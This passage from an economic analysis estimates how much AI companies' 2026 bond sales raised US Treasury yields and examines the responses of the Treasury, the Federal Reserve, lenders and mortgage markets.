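The true figure could be smaller for three reasons. The Fed made its purchases when markets were still recovering from a financial crisis and prices may have been easier to move. Those purchases also led investors to expect that the Fed would keep short-term rates low, whereas Amazon's bond sales can't lead them to expect that the Fed will keep rates high. Other companies have also been selling fewer 30-year bonds, which offsets some of the hyperscalers' supply.

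The main reason to expect a larger figure is that investors look ahead. Laubach used forecasts of debt five years away, reasoning that today's long-term yields should already reflect them. In 2026, investors learned about future borrowing as well as that year's bonds, because the companies also raised their spending plans for 2027 and beyond. If investors came to expect $1 trillion more in AI companies' dollar bonds by 2030 than they had expected in January, that would be $1.2 trillion in ten-year equivalents at the same ratio, or 3.75% of today's GDP. The estimates would then rise to 11 to 23 basis points based on the debt research and 21 to 35 based on the research on purchases.

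The answer depends less on how many bonds the companies sold in 2026 than on how much investors revised their expectations of borrowing over the next few years. Nobody has measured that revision directly. A trillion dollars is a high guess for dollar bonds alone, since investors already expected heavy borrowing at the start of the year, but it isn't absurd given that Goldman forecasts $400 billion of hyperscaler bond sales for 2027.

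### What the banks estimate

Bank of America thinks the surge in corporate debt has added about 0.3 percentage points to the 10-year yield, and Nomura puts technology companies' borrowing at 25% of what the Treasury issues in bonds, according to Mark (2026) in *AI borrowing is getting so big it's pushing Treasury yields higher*. Both figures circulated widely in August.

Nomura's 25% compares quantities, much like AMRO's one-fifth, and does not measure how much of the rise in yields AI explains. Mark took the wording from a 17 August post on X by an account called Hedgie. Bloomberg published "AI Is Driving Up Treasury Yields", which MSCI cites as an example of the argument, on the same day. Mark links to what appears to be Yahoo Finance's copy of that article, so Bloomberg is probably the source of both bank figures. The post and Mark's article both add commentary, but neither explains how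 Nomura defines a technology company or which Treasury bonds it counts.

Bank of America's figure of 30 basis points is an effect on yields, but it covers all corporate borrowing, "including AI borrowing". Hyperscalers accounted for about a third of the increase in corporate bond sales. A third of the effect would be about 10 basis points, although their share should be somewhat larger because their bonds have longer maturities.

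Thirty basis points is a lot even for all companies together. Corporate bond sales through August were about $435 billion higher than a year earlier, or 1.4% of GDP. To raise the 10-year yield by 30 basis points, each 1% of GDP in extra sales would have to add about 22 basis points, more than twice the highest response in the research on central-bank purchases. That holds even if every dollar of the new bonds carried as much risk as a 10-year note. Bank of America may have allowed for sales that investors expect in later years, or its economists may think the market has become less able to absorb long bonds. Mark doesn't give the bank's method, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

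The 30-basis-point estimate also fits poorly with PIMCO's estimate of the term premium's contribution. The 10-year yield rose by about 50 basis points between the start of January and late August, so 30 basis points would be three-fifths of the rise. PIMCO attributed only 13 basis points of the rise through late May to the term premium. Both estimates could be right if most of the effect came during the summer, when Amazon sold its $25 billion of bonds and hyperscalers' spreads widened, or if much of it came through expected rates.

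### How Warsh and others weigh the causes

Kevin Warsh gave the AI argument its most prominent endorsement on 16 September. When a reporter asked why the 10-year yield had risen, he said competition for capital from the hyperscalers "partly explains the increase in yields", according to Roytburg. He also named a stronger economy and the Iran war, which he said was visible in the prices of both crude oil and refined fuels such as diesel, and said his list was incomplete.

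Warsh gave no figure, and "partly" could describe an effect of 3 basis points or 30, so his remark is compatible with every row of the table above. It does show that the head of the central bank considered the effect real enough to mention without being asked about AI.

Warsh left the federal deficit off his list, though he may still think it matters, since he has said that the Fed should "stay in our lane" and leave the budget to Congress. He also left out the Fed's own expected rate rises, which are the largest cause according to the term-premium models. Having just raised rates, he might reasonably see those rises as a result of growth and oil prices rather than a separate cause. But listeners who took his three reasons as a full account would have overestimated the role of AI borrowing, because the list omitted two of the strongest competing explanations.

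TwentyFour Asset Management's view fits the numbers better. It thinks hyperscaler bonds add to the pressure on long-term yields but did not cause it, and that deficits, Japanese investors and persistent inflation matter more. It expects the pressure to last because it expects AI spending to keep growing until at least 2028. In that case, an effect of 5 or 10 basis points a year would add up to a rise the Treasury would notice, even though it explains little of the 2026 rise.

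According to ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, FT Alphaville reached a similar conclusion by comparing quantities. But FT Alphaville also found that hyperscalers account for about half of the change in the gross supply of duration, which is the best evidence for a larger effect. If the change in supply caused the entire 20- to 40-basis-point rise in the term premium, AI companies' share would be 10 to 20 basis points. This estimate is generous because it attributes none of the rise in the term premium to Japan, central banks or a worse outlook for deficits. Even so, something other than AI companies' bonds would explain at least three-quarters of the rise in the 10-year yield.

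## How the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the borrowers respond

The loop Ma described in August, in which higher yields widen the deficit and lead to more borrowing, takes years to build up. On $40 trillion of debt, a rise of 10 basis points adds $40 billion a year to interest costs, but only once the Treasury has refinanced all of it at the higher rate.

### How quickly higher yields reach the budget

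Even the $40 billion is too high. Only $31.4 trillion of the debt is marketable, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Presentation to TBAC* (2026), a set of charts for its borrowing advisory committee. The government owes most of the rest to itself. The eventual cost of 10 basis points is therefore closer to $31 billion, and it builds up slowly:

| Debt | Amount | Extra yearly interest from 10 basis points |
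|---|---|---|
| Treasury bills, all due within a year | $7.0 trillion | $7.0 billion |
| Notes and bonds sold in fiscal 2026 | $4.4 trillion | $4.4 billion |
| The 10-, 20- and 30-year securities among them | $0.92 trillion | $0.9 billion |
| All marketable debt, once refinanced | $31.4 trillion | $31.4 billion |

After a year, the Treasury is paying a little over a third of the added interest cost, mostly on bills. The rest takes much longer to build up. About $2.8 trillion of privately held notes and bonds matured in fiscal 2026, and at that pace the Treasury would need seven to nine years to replace those outstanding. The newest 30-year bonds mature in 2056.

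AI companies' bonds should mainly affect long-term yields, so their cost to the Treasury builds up even more slowly. If they add 7 basis points to those yields, the Treasury pays about $650 million more in annual interest on each year's sales of 10-, 20- and 30-year securities. After ten years of such sales, the extra interest reaches about $6.5 billion a year. With the highest estimate of the effect, 35 basis points, it would reach about $32 billion a year.

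Interest costs will rise far more than this for other reasons. The average rate on the debt was about 3.4% in 2025, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns for lower federal debt. New 10-year notes pay about 5%, so costs will rise as the Treasury replaces maturing debt, even if yields don't change. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a Washington group with similar aims, reports in *CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects interest to grow from $970 billion in 2025 to $2.1 trillion in 2036. That forecast is already out of date because it was based on an average 10-year yield of 4.1% in 2026 and 4.3% in 2027, as CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) shows.

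The extra debt then has its own effect on yields. According to CRFB's *1% Higher Interest Rates Add $3.5 Trillion in Debt*, rates one percentage point above the forecast for a decade would add that amount to the debt. Ten basis points at every maturity would add about $350 billion, or 0.7% of GDP in 2036 if the economy grows by 4% a year before adjusting for inflation. Since each percentage point of GDP in extra debt raises interest rates by roughly 2 to 4 basis points, the loop would turn the original 10 basis points into about 11.5 to 13. It makes the problem somewhat worse but doesn't run out of control. (Investors who began to doubt that Congress would ever reduce the deficit might react much more strongly than those estimates suggest.)

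### Buying back long bonds and selling more bills

The Treasury has to borrow whatever the deficit requires, but it can choose how much interest-rate risk it sells. In a buyback, it buys old bonds and pays for them by selling new securities. If it buys long bonds and sells bills, investors hold as much government debt as before but much less interest-rate risk.

The Treasury used to buy back at most $2 billion of long-term bonds at a time. In August, the Treasury expanded the buyback programme within a day of the 30-year yield reaching its highest level since 2007, according to TwentyFour Asset Management. The U.S. Treasury's *Tentative Schedule of Treasury Buyback Operations* (2026), in the version published on 9 September, set a limit of $6 billion for the next day's purchase and limits of at least $4 billion for six more purchases up to 4 November.

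The seven limits total at least $30 billion, compared with $14 billion under the old limit. If the bonds averaged 15 years to maturity in the shorter group and 25 in the longer one, the extra $16 billion would remove about $24 billion in ten-year equivalents. One $25 billion bond sale by Amazon adds about $30 billion on the same measure.

The announcement may have mattered more than the purchases, if it persuaded investors that the Treasury would step in whenever long-term yields rose too far. Axios reported that the department was considering a larger intervention, and that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, a former colleague of Bessent's, had criticised it for interfering with a healthy market. Lower Treasury yields also make it cheaper for Amazon to sell 30-year bonds, so a successful buyback could encourage some of the borrowing it was meant to offset.

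Between May 2024 and July 2026, investors offered about ten times as many 20- to 30-year bonds as the Treasury was willing to buy. But on 17 November they offered only $4.5 billion against a limit of $6 billion, and the Treasury bought just $1.18 billion, according to an EconoTimes report published the next day. The previous seven operations had each drawn offers of between $10.5 billion and $46.4 billion. Presumably the sellers were asking too much, which suggests that they didn't have more long bonds than they wanted, though one weak operation could be a fluke.

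Selling more bills is a more powerful tool. For July to September, the Treasury planned to raise $739 billion from private investors, and expected bills to supply $409 billion of new borrowing. At its quarterly refunding in November, it offered $125 billion of notes and bonds, only $28 billion of it new cash, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Quarterly Refunding Statement of Assistant Secretary for Financial Markets Hunter McMaster* (2026). The $125 billion total was the same as a year earlier, although the Treasury's needs are growing. The Treasury expects to borrow $800 billion from January to March, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Expects $618 Billion in Fourth-Quarter Borrowing, $10 Billion Below August Estimate* (2026). If notes and bonds again raise about $360 billion after repayments, and buybacks use $50 billion, bills will have to supply $490 billion.

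The Treasury has been hinting at larger auctions for a year. In November 2025 it said that it had begun "to preliminarily consider" them (Cooper, Lundh and Sokolis, 2025, *UST Deep Dive*). Newsquawk (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Treasury still expected to keep auction sizes unchanged, while the Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee suggested changing that guidance to leave more room for increases in fiscal 2027. The committee's November letter listed "stronger economic activity and associated financing needs" first among its reasons for higher expected interest rates. Larger auctions of long bonds would add to the pressure on yields from the hyperscalers' bond sales.

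The Treasury could instead offset the companies' bonds almost completely. The $250 billion in ten-year equivalents that the hyperscalers added in 2026 carries as much interest-rate risk as $130 billion of 30-year Treasuries. The Treasury sold $276 billion of 30-year bonds in fiscal 2026, so it could have sold about half as many and issued $130 billion more in bills. That would have raised bills' share of marketable debt by only 0.4 percentage points. This would be harder to repeat in 2027. If the hyperscalers sold the $400 billion of bonds that Goldman expects, all in dollars, the Treasury would have to cut nearly all of its 30-year bond sales to offset them.

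Relying on bills also exposes the government to the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. September's quarter-point rise adds about $17.5 billion a year to the cost of $7.0 trillion in bills, once they have all been replaced. That is 27 times the $650 million that AI borrowing might add to the cost of a year's sales of long-term securities. In April, the International Monetary Fund had warned about the growing reliance on short-term debt, according to The Star's *IMF says Treasuries losing premium, warns on debt management* (2026). Avoiding a few basis points on long bonds may not justify much more of this exposure.

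### What a rate rise does when the largest borrowers ignore it

The Federal Reserve raises rates to make people and companies spend less. But even if September's quarter-point increase had passed fully into long-term corporate yields, the hyperscalers would have paid only about $520 million a year more on the $208 billion of dollar bonds they sold in 2026. That is less than 0.1% of their capital spending, so it would be unlikely to stop them from building a data centre.

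If AI companies don't cut back when interest rates rise, other borrowers have to cut back more. In a hypothetical case, the Fed wants to reduce spending by $300 billion, and each percentage-point rise in rates makes home buyers and ordinary companies cut $600 billion. If AI companies also cut $400 billion per point, a rise of 0.3 points is enough. If they cut nothing, the Fed has to raise rates by half a point, and home buyers and ordinary companies make the entire $300 billion cut. The Treasury also pays more on its bills, while AI companies keep selling bonds.

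Rate rises may affect the companies more through the stock market. Higher rates make distant profits less valuable, which tends to lower the share prices of companies that promise large profits in the 2030s. When its share price falls, a company has to sell more shares to raise the same amount of money, and its shareholders may start asking it to spend less.

The Fed also influences long-term yields through the roughly $4.5 trillion of Treasuries it owns. The large bond dealers that trade with the Fed expect it to move towards bills and shorter securities over time, according to Newsquawk. Other investors would then have to hold more long bonds. But the Fed would be a reliable buyer of bills, which would make it easier for the Treasury to issue fewer long bonds.

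### Whether the companies are really indifferent to yields

Bessent's phrase "almost yield-agnostic" fits the companies' decisions about how much to build. TwentyFour Asset Management calls them "not price sensitive issuers" and says they absorbed a rise in their borrowing costs and "changed nothing". Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds in July at about 120 basis points over Treasuries, roughly twice the spread of a year earlier, according to analysts quoted by CTV News. The extra spread costs it about $150 million a year. By the end of the month, Amazon had raised its capital spending forecast (Ma, 2026, *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last forever*).

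The phrase fits less well with how the companies raise the money. A company that didn't care about its borrowing costs could just sell 30-year dollar bonds, but the hyperscalers also sell shares and borrow in other currencies. Aviva Investors reports that Alphabet expanded a programme of share sales to $84.75 billion. Oracle sold $5 billion of preferred stock that converts into ordinary shares, and planned to sell another $20 billion of shares. Alphabet has borrowed in euros, sterling, yen, Swiss francs, and Canadian and Australian dollars, and Amazon sold C$14 billion of bonds in its first Canadian deal.

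These choices have different effects on Treasuries:

- **Shares** carry no bond duration. If Alphabet had sold $84.75 billion of dollar bonds instead, it would have added about $100 billion in ten-year equivalents. But selling shares doesn't relieve any pressure that comes from the investment itself.
- **Bonds in other currencies** move the interest-rate risk abroad, but only if the company leaves the debt in that currency. If Amazon swaps its euro payments into fixed dollar payments, the dealer on the other side receives fixed dollars, and the risk comes back to the American market.
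- **Private and off-balance-sheet borrowing** can end up in the bond market anyway. Companies have sold close to $100 billion of bonds backed by data-centre projects since Meta's first such deal in October 2025, according to Aviva Investors. A long fixed-rate bond adds the same duration whether Meta or a separate company owes the money.

Ma reports a Nikkei estimate that the five American tech giants have $1.65 trillion in off-balance-sheet obligations, eight times the figure four years earlier. Moody's estimates the total at $1.2 trillion and attributes more than $820 billion of that to data centres still under construction.

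### Lending limits and the price of default insurance

Lenders' rules may restrain the companies' borrowing more than higher yields do. Many pension funds and insurers hold no more than 2% or 3% of their assets in any one company's debt, Karen Choi of Capital Group told CTV News. Once a fund reaches its limit for Amazon, it can't buy more of Amazon's debt at any yield, and Amazon has to find another buyer. If many funds reach their limits at about the same time, the spread over Treasuries could jump rather than widen gradually.

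Banks have limits too, but they can lend beyond them by buying credit default swaps. Suppose a bank can risk at most $4 billion on Oracle but wants to lend it $5 billion. It can buy protection on the last $1 billion, so that another firm bears that loss if Oracle defaults. If the loan pays 1.5 percentage points more than the bank's own funding costs and the protection costs 1.3 points, the bank keeps 0.2 points on that $1 billion. If the price of protection rises to 1.7 points, the bank loses money on the last $1 billion and has no reason to lend it.

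MSCI finds that the cost of insuring most hyperscalers' debt against default has risen even more than their bond spreads, and expects this to restrain future borrowing. Demand for this insurance has been strong enough that Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft joined the main American index of credit default swaps in March.

These limits should weaken reverse crowding out. A fund that has bought all the Amazon debt it is allowed to own puts its next dollar somewhere else, perhaps into Treasuries, so Amazon pays more of the cost of its own borrowing. Brill goes further and suggests that credit may determine the pace of the AI build-out. If so, the companies would be far from indifferent to credit conditions, although so far the limits have raised their costs without visibly reducing their plans.

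### Whether the borrowing has slowed

The hyperscalers seem to have almost stopped selling bonds for about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October. BNP Paribas had counted $220 billion of bond sales by 10 August, and Brill's figures, which leave out the sales of late October and November, add up to $229 billion. The two counts may differ in what they include, but the $9 billion difference suggests there were few large deals in between. The companies then raised about $67 billion between 29 October and 5 November, and Alphabet borrowed again on 19 November.

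The pause coincided with the steepest part of the rise in Treasury yields, so yields may affect at least when the companies borrow. A more ordinary explanation for October is that companies rarely sell bonds in the weeks before their quarterly results. September is harder to explain this way because it is usually a busy month for corporate bonds. Reuters found that buyers that month were wary of AI debt and were competing for other companies' bonds.

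If the companies were waiting for lower interest rates, they didn't wait long, and Oracle and Meta ended up paying more than 7% on 20-year notes. A borrower that delays a debt sale by two months and then sells everything at those rates changes the timing of the pressure on Treasuries, but hardly changes the amount.

### Mortgages and borrowers abroad

A rise in long-term Treasury yields affects American home buyers much sooner than the government, because a new borrower immediately pays the higher rate on the whole loan. If a rise of 7 basis points passed fully into mortgage rates, taking them from 7% to 7.07%, a 30-year loan of $400,000 would cost about $19 more a month. A rise of 82 basis points, which is how much the 10-year yield has risen since January, would add about $224 a month. Homeowners who already have fixed-rate mortgages pay nothing extra, but they have more reason not to move.

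Mortgage rates could rise further if investors sold mortgage bonds to buy AI companies' debt, a possibility Torsten Slok raised in January. That would hurt home buyers but relieve some of the pressure on the Treasury, because investors would not need to sell as many Treasuries.

Borrowing in other currencies also spreads the competition to other countries. Aviva Investors reports that Alphabet and Amazon together account for about 3% of investment-grade corporate debt in Canadian dollars and more than 4% in Swiss francs. In the euro area, they were the largest non-financial corporate issuers in 2026. Some European companies reportedly avoided selling bonds on the same days as the Americans, according to *Big tech, big debt* (Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues, 2026) on the European Central Bank's blog.

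Duquerroy and colleagues found that the hyperscalers' borrowing did little harm to European borrowers up to late August. Orders for European companies' bonds stayed strong, and there was no visible effect on government yields. But orders for the hyperscalers' own euro bonds began to weaken in mid-2026. BNY also sees "growing saturation" in their non-dollar sales, and by November Hedgeweek's *AI debt surge threatens European credit markets as bond issuance accelerates* described growing pressure on European bond markets. If foreign buyers don't want more of the hyperscalers' bonds, more of the borrowing will return to dollars and compete with Treasuries again.

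### If AI spending falls

A gradual fall in AI spending should lower Treasury yields. CTV News notes that any retreat by the tech companies could support long-term Treasuries. If investors stopped expecting an extra $1 trillion of AI companies' dollar bonds by 2030, the 10-year yield would fall by 11 to 35 basis points, based on the earlier estimates for that amount. It would probably fall further because the economy would be weaker and investors would expect the Fed to cut rates. On 17 November, the day of the disappointing buyback, large technology shares dropped and Treasury yields fell to their lowest of the session.

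The government's budget would offset some of the relief. Federal receipts are about 17% of GDP, so each 1% fall in GDP costs the Treasury roughly $55 billion a year if receipts fall in proportion. GDP would have to fall by almost 4% before the lost revenue matched the $208 billion of dollar bonds that the hyperscalers sold in 2026. A smaller fall would be enough if spending on unemployment benefits also rose. But the Treasury could cover the gap with short-term bills, so investors would still hold less interest-rate risk.

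A sudden fall would be more dangerous. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers have potential exposures of slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). This covers debt, leases, guarantees, purchase commitments and backup credit. A company can quickly cancel a planned data centre, but it still has to pay rent on those it already leases. If its income fell at the same time, or a developer defaulted on loans the company had guaranteed, the company might have to borrow more even while spending less.

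The Bank also says that these arrangements can hide who would bear the losses. Investors who can't tell may sell whatever they can, including Treasuries. In March 2020, the 10-year yield rose from 0.54% to 1.18% in nine days as investors worldwide sold Treasuries to raise cash. The Fed had to buy enormous amounts to calm the market. It would find it harder to buy on that scale if it were still fighting inflation.

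Unwinding some of the hedges on AI bonds would push Treasury yields down, because a bank that had sold Treasuries to protect itself would buy them back when it sold the corporate bonds. That demand and the usual rush to safety make a lasting rise in Treasury yields unlikely unless inflation also stays high. The Bank of England said in November that the effect on wider markets had been limited since July, though weaker AI borrowers were already paying wider spreads.
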